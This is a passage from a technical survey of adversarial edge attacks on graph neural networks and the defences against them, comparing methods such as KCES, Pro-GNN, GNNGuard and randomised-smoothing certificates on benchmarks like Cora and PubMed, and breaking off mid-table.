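Large groups of linked nodes produce strong patterns, while a stray edge between two groups contributes mostly to weak ones. Suppose a graph has two groups of ten nodes, with every possible link inside each group, a self-loop on every node and one added edge between the groups. Keeping only the two strongest patterns reduces the weight of the added edge from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the genuine links close to 1. If the attacker instead deletes one link inside a group, the same approximation gives the missing link a weight of 0.84. GCN-SVD can therefore partly reverse both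 kinds of edit that DICE makes, at least when the groups are this clearly separated. On a sparse graph such as Cora, many genuine citations also contribute mostly to weak patterns, and the approximation loses them.

Pro-GNN learns a new graph while it trains the network. An experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues shows why this might work. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified one Cora-ML node with 99.8% confidence. When they let training adjust the edge weights, the GCN classified the node correctly with 91.2% confidence.

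Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, add rules about what the learned graph $S$ should look like. They found that Metattack quickly raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of patterns needed to describe it exactly, and connects nodes with very different features. Pro-GNN therefore looks for a graph that makes

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^T\hat L X)$$

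small. The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received. The second favours few edges, and the third, the sum of the singular values, favours low rank. The last term grows when linked nodes have different features. Pro-GNN adds the network's training loss to this sum and then alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the graph fixed and update the network's weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed, take a gradient step on $S$, shrink its singular values and entries, and cut the entries off at 0 and 1.

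### Scoring an edge by what its removal changes

KCES, the pruning method that Jia and colleagues propose, deletes the edges that most affect a quantity called graph kernel complexity. It works before training:

1. Average each node's features with its neighbours' as a GCN does, and scale the result $\tilde x_i$ to length one.
2. Group the nodes into as many clusters as there are classes, and give each cluster a number. These numbers form the vector $\hat y$.
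3. For each pair of nodes, compute $s=\tilde x_i^T\tilde x_j$ and set $H_{ij}=s\,(\pi-\arccos s)/2\pi$.
4. Compute the complexity $2\,\hat y^TH^{-1}\hat y/N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes.
5. Remove one edge, recompute the complexity, and record the absolute change as the edge's score. Repeat for every edge.
6. Delete the highest-scoring share of edges and train any network on the remaining graph.

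The complexity is high when nodes with similar averaged features have different labels. For two nodes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the complexity is 4.2 when their similarity $s$ is 0.1 and 17.5 when $s$ is 0.9. A cross-class edge tends to raise the complexity because it makes the averaged features of the two nodes it connects more alike.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the square root of the complexity is the main term in an upper bound on a network's test error. This doesn't justify the pruning rule, because removing an edge adds the square root of its score to their bound, so removing a higher-scoring edge gives a weaker guarantee. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so a very useful edge can score as high as a harmful one.

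The evidence for the rule is therefore experimental. On Cora and PubMed graphs attacked with Metattack, removing high-scoring edges improved or preserved accuracy, removing low-scoring edges reduced it substantially, and removing edges at random had an effect in between.

### The comparison at 25% edits

Jia and colleagues compared KCES with older defences, most of them run with the *DeepRobust* library. The table gives accuracy in percent. KCES uses a GCN after pruning. Both attacks edit 25% of the edges before training.

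| Graph | Attack | GCN | RGCN | Pro-GNN | SVD | Jaccard | GNNGuard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | None | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.7 | – | – | 96.0 |
| Polblogs | DICE | 71.5 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 76.5 | – | – | 93.0 |
| Polblogs | Metattack | 63.1 | 62.7 | 65.2 | 81.3 | – | – | 82.7 |
| Cora | None | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Cora | DICE | 76.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 82.6 |
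| Cora | Metattack | 53.1 | 51.4 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | None | 72.5 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Citeseer | DICE | 67.7 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| Citeseer | Metattack | 57.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| PubMed | None | 85.7 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 86.2 |
| PubMed | DICE | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
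| PubMed | Metattack | 46.1 | 46.0 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| Flickr | None | 56.2 | 39.6 | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Flickr | DICE | 51.7 | 47.3 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Flickr | Metattack | 36.9 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 76.6 |

On Cora, the older defences help little against DICE. Jaccard gains one point over the undefended GCN, and the other four do worse, some only slightly. Results on PubMed look similar, with gains of 1.3 points for Jaccard and 0.6 for GNNGuard. The defences help more on Citeseer, where Pro-GNN gains 4.4 points and Jaccard 3.4. On Polblogs, SVD is the best older method in the table, but its five-point gain still leaves accuracy 19 points below the clean GCN.

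RGCN is less accurate than the GCN under both attacks on all five graphs. Jia and colleagues sometimes describe RGCN as adversarial training, but it defends against attacks with Gaussian representations and attention, so these results are weak evidence of how well the min-max training described earlier works.

The same experiment compares the noisy GCN from the previous section with an undefended GCN. Under DICE, the noisy GCN reached 73.6% on Cora, 2.6 points below the undefended GCN. It was also slightly below the undefended GCN on Citeseer, PubMed and Flickr, but 2.3 points above it on Polblogs. Hidden noise therefore gives no general protection against DICE at this rate.

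### Why DICE is harder to clean up than Metattack

DICE does less damage than Metattack, so a defence has less to repair. Cleaning also lowers accuracy because it removes or weakens genuine edges. On Cora, GNNGuard loses only 3.4 points to DICE, less than half of the GCN's 7.5, but it starts 4.8 points lower and so finishes behind. Its lower starting accuracy hardly matters against Metattack.

The two attacks also add different kinds of edges. Jin and colleagues found that Metattack tends to connect nodes with very different features, and a similarity filter is designed to remove such edges. DICE chooses its cross-class pairs at random, so some will share enough words to pass the filter. On Cora, Jaccard recovers about 73% of the accuracy that the GCN loses to Metattack, but only 13% of what it loses to DICE.

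DICE also deletes edges in about half of its edits, and pruning cannot restore them. This is a minor obstacle on Cora. With an even split of additions and deletions, DICE at 25% lowers homophily from 0.81 to about 0.69. A filter that removed every added edge and nothing else would raise it to 0.78, with 12.5% fewer edges than the original graph. KCES's accuracy of 82.6% is therefore plausible for a method that finds most of the added edges, and the older filters' weak results must come mainly from poor choices of which edges to remove.

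The Flickr results are poor evidence of robustness. As noted earlier, random edits raise the GCN's accuracy on this graph. Jaccard and GNNGuard already beat the GCN by about 18 points on the clean graph, so most of their 22-point lead under DICE exists without the attack. Pro-GNN's accuracy rises from 54.7% without an attack to 71.2% under DICE.

### How much of the KCES lead to believe

KCES has the highest accuracy in every row of the table that involves an attack. Its lead is largest on Polblogs under DICE, at 16.6 points over SVD. But Jia and colleagues designed KCES and also ran the competing methods, so they had more reason and opportunity to tune KCES well than to tune the others.

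The share of edges that KCES deletes is especially important. Jia and colleagues try values from 10% to 90% and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. A defender with labelled validation nodes could do the same, but this search lets KCES adapt its pruning to the strength of the attack, which a defence with a fixed threshold cannot do. The paper does not describe an equally broad search for the other methods.

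Another experiment in the paper, which varies the number of clusters from 2 to 30 on Cora, again under Metattack at 25%, gives some idea of the uncertainty. KCES scores between 79.9% and 81.3%, which is 1.7 to 3.1 points below the 83.0% in the main comparison. These scores would still beat every older defence in the table on Cora, but a similar drop on Citeseer would leave KCES close to Jaccard.

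Jia and colleagues expect smaller benefits on graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes, because the clusters come from averaged features. They also found only limited gains against attacks on the features themselves.

### A filter that can fall back on the node's own features

DCQ-GNN, the spectral filter model of Yan and colleagues, keeps every edge and changes how the network combines neighbours. It uses the normalised Laplacian $L=I-\hat A$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, here without self-loops. Multiplying the features by $L$ subtracts the weighted sum of a node's neighbours from the node's own features. Applying it twice brings in nodes two steps away. In each layer, the network computes four versions of the features:

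- a low-pass version, $\beta(I-L/\tilde\lambda)^2X$, which smooths features over neighbours
- a mid-pass version, $\frac{4\beta}{\tilde\lambda^2}(\tilde\lambda L-L^2)X$
- a high-pass version, such as $\frac{\beta}{\tilde\lambda^2}L^2X$, which emphasises differences between neighbours
- an all-pass version, $X$, which ignores the edges.

The network learns the scale $\beta$ and the cutoff $\tilde\lambda$. The low-pass and high-pass filters each also have a version with the opposite curvature. A gate gives each node its own four weights, summing to one, and the network adds up the weighted versions. Unlike GPRGNN, DCQ-GNN can therefore rely on the edges at one node and on the original features at another.

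The table compares it with the other networks that Yan and colleagues tested against DICE. FAGCN mixes smoothed features with differences between neighbours, and BernNet and JacobiConv learn filters that reach further across the graph. Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | WikiCS, clean | WikiCS, 10% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.0 | 60.6 | 88.5 | 67.4 |
| GAT | 84.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 69.0 |
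| FAGCN | 83.6 | 62.9 | 89.2 | 78.4 |
| BernNet | 83.8 | 71.9 | 89.5 | 82.4 |
| JacobiConv | 83.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 | 82.6 |
| DCQ-GNN | 85.5 | 77.6 | 89.6 | 85.6 |

On PubMed, DCQ-GNN is 1.1 points ahead of the GCN before the attack and 18.2 points ahead under attack, so almost all of its final lead comes from losing less accuracy, unlike WT-AWP's lead on Cora. BernNet and JacobiConv achieve most of the same improvement, and DCQ-GNN adds another three points. On WikiCS, it beats BernNet by a clearer margin of 5.7 points.

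Yan and colleagues attribute the robustness to "structural interference cancellation". They consider the filter $I-\hat A^2$ and an attacker who connects a target $u$ to a node $v$ whose neighbours all resemble $v$. In a GCN, the new edge adds about $x_v/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ to the target, where $x_v$ is the feature vector of $v$, and $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of $u$ and $v$. The two-step term $\hat A^2X$ adds nearly the same amount through $v$, and the filter subtracts it.

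The argument has a gap, because $I-\hat A^2$ contains no one-step term for the subtraction to cancel. The bad edge still changes the output by about as much as in a GCN, but with the opposite sign. The mid-pass filter can produce this cancellation, since it equals $\hat A-\hat A^2$ when $\tilde\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1/4$. But it would also cancel the contribution of a neighbour that is joined by a good edge and surrounded by similar nodes, so it cannot separate good edges from bad ones.

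The gate and the all-pass version offer a simpler explanation, because an edge attack cannot change a node's own features. Yan and colleagues remove each part of the network in turn, but only on clean graphs, so their results don't show whether this explanation is right. They also don't test a network that uses only node features. On PubMed, where features are informative and 60% of the nodes have training labels, such a network would show how much of the 85.6% depends on edges.

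DCQ-GNN and KCES reach similar accuracy on PubMed, but these results are not a fair basis for ranking them, because the undefended GCN lost far more accuracy in one experiment than in the other.

### GJDNet and pruning by robustness scores

*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) filters neighbours and also changes the classifier. The network projects the features into three smaller spaces, compares each node with its neighbours in each space, and excludes neighbours whose similarity is far from the local mean or median. Training pulls nodes of the same class towards a common centre and pushes the centres of different classes apart. At prediction time, each class occupies a ball around its centre, and the network rejects nodes that lie outside every ball.

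Cui and colleagues tested a Min-Max attack, Nettack and random edits, but not DICE. Under Min-Max at 25% on Cora, GJDNet reached 77.7% and the GCN 73.9%. GJDNet already had more than half of that lead on the clean graph. On PubMed, GJDNet reached 68.0%, while SimPGCN, an older method that also connects nodes with similar features, reached 77.1%.

Their figures for the older defences are very different from those of Jia and colleagues. Both groups ran a Min-Max attack on PubMed at 25%:

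| Source | GCN | Jaccard | SVD | RGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 62.5 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | 55.7 | 84.5 | 80.5 | 54.6 |

Jaccard adds 0.2 points in one experiment and 28.8 in the other. The threshold could explain this, because a filter that removes edges only between papers with no shared words would remove very few if most abstracts have some words in common. Whatever the cause, a new method can look much better or worse depending on how its authors set up the existing methods it is compared with.

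Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, trains a GCN and builds a second graph by linking each node to its nearest neighbours in the hidden layer. The method compares the two graphs and gives high scores to original edges whose endpoints lie far apart in the comparison. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of Citeseer's edges lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%.

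Wang then added up to 678 cross-class edges to both graphs without retraining. With all 678 added, the GCN's accuracy was 66.2% on the original graph and 66.3% on the pruned one, a difference of one test paper in a thousand. With fewer added edges, accuracy was higher on the original graph. Accuracy is more stable on the pruned graph, but pruning itself lowers it by as much as the attack would have. Because the pruning came before the attack, the experiment does not test whether the scores can identify edges added by an attacker.

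### Running costs

Jia and colleagues measured total time and memory on PubMed under Metattack at 10%, including any cleaning and 200 epochs of training.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Jaccard | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| KCES | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| SVD | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| RGCN | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| GNNGuard | 415 | 9.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 | 17.5 |

Pro-GNN takes about two hours because it repeatedly updates a full matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes. It ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv. On that dataset, KCES kept 58.6% accuracy under a 10% PR-BCD attack, at least four percentage points more than the undefended GCN or GAT. KCES avoids recomputing the whole matrix for each edge by working on small neighbourhoods and updating the inverse step by step.

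DCQ-GNN needs no separate graph-cleaning step. On Actor, a graph of 7,600 film actors, a three-layer version took 5.9 milliseconds per epoch, compared with 8.2 for BernNet and 12.3 for JacobiConv.

Changing how a network is trained can also improve its accuracy on a cleaned graph, with little extra computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test two training schedules. The first trains the network on node features and then fine-tunes it with the edges, while the second introduces the edges gradually. Under Metattack at 20% on Cora, the first schedule raised GCN-Jaccard's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0%, and the second raised it to 81.2% and doubled the training speed.

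## Re-evaluations: attacks fitted to the defence and standardised benchmarks

Most of the defences in the previous section were tested against edits chosen at random or to harm an undefended GCN. An attacker who knows that a filter deletes edges between dissimilar papers can connect similar papers instead. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. One large study fitted adaptive attacks to seven defences, and a later benchmark tested attacks and defences under uniform conditions.

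### Why a fixed attack gives only an upper estimate

A network's robust accuracy at a given budget is its lowest accuracy on any graph the attacker can reach. DICE produces one such graph, so

$$\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\mathrm{acc}(f,\tilde G)\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}(f,\tilde G_{\mathrm{DICE}}).$$

A 5% budget on Cora allows 264 edits, which can be chosen in more than $10^{1200}$ ways. Ten runs of DICE test ten of these choices. The average accuracy over those runs is a good estimate of accuracy under random DICE edits, but accuracy under the worst choice could be far lower.

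The gap between accuracy under DICE and the minimum accuracy under any permitted edits can also differ between networks. Suppose a defended network keeps 80% accuracy under DICE and a GCN keeps 76%, but the worst permitted edits would leave them at 30% and 50%. The defended network would then look more robust under DICE despite being less robust in the worst case. This can easily happen with a defence that filters out the kind of edge DICE adds but leaves other edges alone.

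### Fitting an attack to each of seven defences

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences into categories. They chose seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence in a category. Five appeared in the previous section: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and RGCN. The sixth, GRAND, randomly blanks out the features of some nodes during training and rewards the network for consistent predictions. The seventh, Soft-Median-GDC, replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so an unusual neighbour gets little weight.

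The re-evaluation did not include adversarial training. Under poisoning, the defender has only the edited graph to train on, so adversarial training might reinforce the attacker's edits. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to differentiate through every attack made during training, which takes a lot of computation.

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend six steps for designing an adaptive attack:

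1. Work out how the defence blocks harmful edits.
2. Try cheap attacks, such as reusing edits that worked on another network.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended network itself.
4. If part of the defence hides or distorts the gradient, replace that part during the search. Restore it for the final test.
5. Use a loss based on classification margins instead of cross-entropy.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size.

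SVD-GCN shows why the fourth step matters. The defence rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its strongest patterns, and the gradient of that calculation is very unstable. The attackers therefore approximated the effect of their edits $\delta A$ by

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}).$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and $P$ is the projection onto the strongest patterns. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ measures how much of a change at node $i$ survives the approximation. An edge between nodes with values of 0.8 and 0.6 keeps about 0.7 of its weight, while an edge between nodes with values of 0.04 and 0.02 keeps only 0.03. The attack can now avoid edits that the defence would erase, and it ends up connecting nodes that have very many neighbours.

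The other defences needed different changes.

| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | The filter deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Choose only pairs that pass the filter |
| Pro-GNN | Edits work only for one random initialisation | Search against several trained copies |
| GRAND | Random blanking makes the gradient noisy | Repeat the same random choices in every round |
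| GNNGuard | A similarity threshold blocks the gradient | Let the gradient through during the search |
| RGCN | Numerical instability when differentiating through training | Increase a small constant in the network |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Possible new neighbours have no gradient | Measure distances to all nodes, not just neighbours |

The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days.

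### How much robustness disappeared

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph labelled Cora ML in the paper, although its size matches the 2,485-node version of Cora described earlier. Mujkanovic and colleagues used five random splits and tuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness without lowering clean accuracy. For comparison, they also applied edits designed for an ordinary GCN to each defence.

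SVD-GCN had the most extreme result. The adaptive attack lowered its accuracy on Cora ML to 24% with 2.5% of edges edited before training, and to 9% with 5% edited after training. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would score 14%. In the poisoning comparison by Jia and colleagues, the same type of defence kept 72.7% accuracy on Cora under DICE at a perturbation rate of 25%, ten times that of the adaptive poisoning attack.

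The paper shows the other defences' accuracies in charts and summarises them with an area score. For attacks on the whole graph, the score is the area between a network's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The measurement stops where the curves cross, because beyond that point a defender would do better to ignore the edges.

For example, suppose the features-only network has 60% accuracy, and a defended network starts at 80% and loses two points for every 1% of edges edited. Their accuracy curves cross when 10% of edges have been edited, and the triangle between them has an area of 100. If an adaptive attack makes accuracy fall twice as fast, the curves cross at 5% and the area is 50.

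Adaptive attacks lowered the area score by 40% on average, across attacks on the whole graph and on single nodes, made before or after training. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative drop in area, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line, a 40% smaller area means that it falls about 1.7 times as fast. The average includes SVD-GCN, whose area under whole-graph evasion was almost zero.

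Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora ML.

This comparison may still overstate the defences' robustness relative to the GCN. Researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, so its measured accuracy under attack is probably closer to its true worst case than that of a defence attacked for the first time.

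A small test on ogbn-arxiv gave a similar result. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of the Jaccard filter for numerical features and attacked it with PR-BCD. The filter helped against edits designed for a GCN but did slightly worse than no defence under an adaptive attack.

They also tested whether edits made for one defence harm another. In 15 of 16 cases, the most damaging edits were designed for the network under test. But edits made for Pro-GNN often worked well against other defences too, so the group published its edited graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but a weak defence can still pass. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made specifically for it.

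### A benchmark with tuned networks and chosen targets

Ngo and colleagues tested attacks and defences in a more practical setting, where neither side knows the other's method. Their benchmark covers seven attacks, four undefended networks and nine defences on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv, and the low-homophily graphs Chameleon and Squirrel. It took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them to tune the networks.

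Each attack uses one to five edge edits to try to change the prediction for one chosen node. The network classified every target correctly before the attack. The targets include nodes with many and few neighbours, and nodes with confident and borderline predictions. The tests use five data splits with three runs each, except on ogbn-arxiv, which has a single split.

The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after the network was retrained on the edited graph. The attacks used a GCN as their surrogate and used no information about GNNGuard.

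| Graph | Edits | GCN, Nettack | GCN, PR-BCD | GNNGuard, Nettack | GNNGuard, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Cora | 5 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Citeseer | 1 | 36.4 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Citeseer | 5 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 22.5 | 17.9 |
| PubMed | 1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| PubMed | 5 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |

GNNGuard was the strongest defence on these three graphs. Across all seven attacks, a single edit changed the prediction for 5.0% of targets in evasion tests and 5.9% in poisoning tests. Some poisoning failures may come from retraining alone, because a new model can misclassify a borderline node even if nobody edits the graph.

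On Chameleon, GNNGuard scored a perfect 0% because it deleted every edge, so edge attacks could not affect its predictions. The score does not reflect any loss of clean accuracy, because the targets were all nodes that GNNGuard already classified correctly.

Including nodes with many neighbours among the targets lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points on average. Averaged over three strong attacks on undefended networks on Cora, the misclassification rate was 88% for nodes with one neighbour and 6% for nodes with 14. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such pattern when they made each node's budget proportional to its degree. The two results are consistent because one edit is a 100% change for a node with one neighbour but a 7% change for a node with 14. Both fit the earlier two-class example, where the number of edits needed grows in proportion to degree.

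Using fixed settings instead of tuned ones also changed the measured success of attacks, by 5.2 points on average and up to 19 points.

No single attack was best everywhere. On Squirrel, one edit fooled the GCN on 1.9% of targets when Nettack chose it and on 69.9% when PR-BCD did. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the GCN look almost immune there.

### The simple attack that beat the complicated ones

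Ngo and colleagues also introduced a simple baseline attack, L1D-RND. For each edit, it chooses at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and connects the target to the one with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one whose own neighbourhood has the largest total feature values. Like DICE, it needs no model or gradient, but it also doesn't need the class labels that DICE uses.

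On Squirrel and Chameleon, L1D-RND ranked among the top three attacks on the GCN. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, it was the weakest of the seven attacks against the GCN but the strongest against GRAND in 26 of 30 tests. The table gives misclassification rates on Cora, in percent, for edits made after training.

| Network | Nettack, 1 edit | L1D-RND, 1 edit | Nettack, 5 edits | L1D-RND, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
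| GCN | 29.6 | 13.2 | 63.7 | 32.1 |
| GRAND | 12.7 | 34.1 | 51.7 | 72.0 |
| GNNGuard | 6.8 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 18.7 |

GRAND appears more robust than the GCN when Nettack is the only attack used. When L1D-RND is included, five edits can fool GRAND on at least 72% of targets, and its advantage over the GCN disappears. Nettack's low success rate against GRAND is evidence only that edits designed for a GCN transfer poorly to GRAND.

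Ngo and colleagues suggest that L1D-RND succeeds because links to well-connected nodes disrupt the flow of information, and because defences are built to resist more calculated edits. L1D-RND is also fast, taking about two seconds to attack 50 PubMed nodes with one edit each, compared with seven minutes for Nettack and more than an hour for projected gradient descent.

### Why knowing the defence seemed to make little difference

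The benchmark compares adaptive and non-adaptive PR-BCD on two defences, RGCN and ElasticGNN, and Ngo and colleagues describe the differences as marginal. With one edit per target on Cora, the adaptive version fooled ElasticGNN on 24.8% of targets and the non-adaptive version on 24.7%. With three edits the rates were 37.9% and 41.6%, and with five they were 50.1% and 50.4%.

An attacker who knows the defence can reuse edits designed for a GCN, so an optimal adaptive attack would never do worse than the non-adaptive one. At three edits, the adaptive attack tested did worse by 3.7 points. Even allowing for random variation, its search probably missed stronger edits. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how robust ElasticGNN is.

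The comparison also doesn't contradict the 40% average from the earlier study, because Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the defended network without redesigning the attack for each defence. They explicitly left defence-specific attacks outside the benchmark's scope. Their comparison also omits GNNGuard, the defence with the best results. Mujkanovic and colleagues got past GNNGuard by letting the gradient through its threshold, and the resulting attack connected nodes with very similar features, which attacks designed for a GCN are not optimised to do.

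Neither study answers the main question about DICE and robust training. The attacks in the benchmark target chosen nodes, not whole graphs, and do not include DICE. Both studies exclude adversarial training, and neither tests a GAT. They are mainly useful here for judging the DICE results that other researchers report.

### A checklist for DICE results

1. Did the edits come before or after training? If they came after, and the test nodes were already in the training graph, the network may have memorised their labels.
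2. Whose labels did DICE use: the true label of every node, or predictions for some of them?
3. How did the researchers count edges? Counting both directions doubles the budget.
4. Did the GCN get as much tuning as the new method?
5. How many data splits did they use? Repeating the training on one split does not show how much the result depends on that split.
6. How accurate is a network that ignores the edges?
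7. Did they run a stronger attack with the same number of edits, preferably one fitted to the defence?

A hypothetical paper about a defence called NewNet reports the following accuracies on Cora, in percent, and claims a 6.5-point improvement in robustness to DICE.

| Network | Clean | DICE, 20% | Metattack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| NewNet | 84.0 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

The paper says that DICE used all true labels and edited the graph after training. Metattack edited it before training, using a GCN as its surrogate. The experiments tested 60 settings for NewNet and used the default settings for the GCN. Both networks ran ten times on one split. The paper gives Cora's size as 10,556 edges.

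The edge count is twice the usual 5,278. If the budget was 20% of this doubled count, DICE made 2,111 edits, equal to 40% of the real edge count. The test would then have been harder than the table suggests, because an even split between additions and deletions would lower homophily from 0.81 to 0.61, whereas a true 20% rate would lower it only to 0.71.

NewNet leads under DICE because it starts 3.0 points higher and falls 3.5 points less. The extra tuning could explain the higher start. The test nodes were in the graph during training, so memorised labels could explain the smaller fall. Holding back the test nodes until training is over would check for this. The ten runs don't rule out memorisation or show whether another split would give the same lead.

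The Metattack column adds little independent support for NewNet's robustness. NewNet loses 4.5 points under Metattack and the GCN loses 5.0, so almost all of NewNet's 3.5-point lead existed before the attack. Metattack also had a quarter of the DICE budget, and the attacker chose the edits to harm a GCN. The results therefore don't show how much an attacker who knew NewNet could harm it with 2,111 edits.

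Both networks should also be compared with a features-only network, which uses no edges. If that network scored 75% on the same split, the GCN under DICE would be slightly less accurate than it, and NewNet would be 5.5 points more accurate. If it scored 81%, neither the GCN nor NewNet would gain anything from the edited graph.

The results support only the conclusion that, on one split, NewNet lost half as much accuracy as an untuned GCN when DICE edited the graph after training, which is narrower than the paper's own claim.

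*GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) first edits a new graph, then adapts a pretrained network to it by learning small vectors, called prompts, and adding them to the node features. With five labelled nodes per class on Cora, one version of the method scored 68.9% on the clean graph, 61.9% under DICE at 50% and 68.3% under Metattack at 25%. GPF-plus, an older prompt method with the same type of pretraining, scored 63.4%, 33.4% and 39.5% in the same three settings.

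The differences are large, and most of the lead comes from smaller drops in accuracy. But DICE had twice Metattack's budget, so the results can't show which attack harms the method more. This version also learns from labels predicted by a network that ignores the edges. That network could account for much of the stability, but the main results table has no row for it.

Song and colleagues also report results under adaptive attacks, using edited graphs from the collection by Mujkanovic and colleagues. Those attacks were fitted to four older defences (SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN) but not to the new one, so its accuracy under an attack fitted to it is still unknown.

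## Certificates: what can be proved about a prediction

An attack that fails shows only that one search found no harmful edits. A certificate is a proof that no set of edits up to a given size can change a prediction, so it covers DICE, Metattack and attacks that nobody has invented yet. While accuracy under a fixed attack is an upper estimate of a classifier's worst case, certified accuracy is a lower one. For a classifier $f$ and a budget of $r$ edits,

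$$\text{certified accuracy at } r\;\le\;\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B_r(G)}\mathrm{acc}(f,\tilde G).$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the classifier gets right and for which the proof covers $r$ edits.

Two methods obtain such proofs by replacing a single prediction with a vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, so a defender who wants it must use the voting classifier instead of the original GCN or GAT.

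### Randomised smoothing

Bojchevski and two colleagues adapted randomised smoothing, a method for images, to graphs. As Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, describe it, the procedure works with any GNN:

1. Train the GNN, preferably on randomly edited graphs.
2. Make many random copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every edge with probability $p_-$ and connect every unconnected pair with probability $p_+$.
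3. Classify the node in each copy and return the most common class.
4. Use the vote count to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a random copy produces this class.
5. Calculate how far $r$ edits could lower that probability. If it must stay above one half, the prediction has a certificate.

The GNN's weights stay fixed throughout, so this is a guarantee against evasion, not poisoning.

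The calculation is easiest when the random copies only lose edges, so that $p_+=0$. Suppose an attacker adds $r$ edges. With probability $p_-^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, leaving a random copy of the clean graph. Even if the GNN misclassifies every other copy, the original class keeps a share of at least $p_-^r\,p$.

If the attacker instead deletes $r$ edges, the copies of the attacked graph match those copies of the clean graph that happened to lose the same $r$ edges. At worst, all the wrong votes on the clean graph came from these copies, so the original class keeps at least $1-(1-p)/p_-^r$ of the votes on the attacked graph.

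With $p=0.97$ and $p_-=0.8$, the original class is guaranteed at least 62% of the vote after two edges are added, but only 49.7% after three, so the certificate covers two additions. It also covers twelve deletions, after which the class still has at least 56%.

More copies give a tighter bound on $p$. If 1,000 copies all agree, then $p$ is at least 0.9954 with 99% confidence, which is enough to certify 21 deletions. If a million copies all agree, the certificate covers 51. But no number of copies can certify four additions at this setting, because $0.8^4$ is only 0.41. The 99% confidence accounts only for the random draw of copies, and the certificate covers any edits the attacker chooses within the budget.

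### Why additions are hard to certify

Adding random edges to the copies helps when the attacker adds edges. Suppose $p_-=0.6$ and the attacker adds two edges. Without random additions, even a unanimous vote on the clean graph guarantees only $0.6^2=36\%$ of the vote after the attack. With $p_+=0.01$, a few copies of the clean graph contain the attacker's edges by chance, so the vote provides some evidence of how the GNN reacts to them.

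| Attacker's edges present in the copy | Share of copies, clean graph | Share of copies, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
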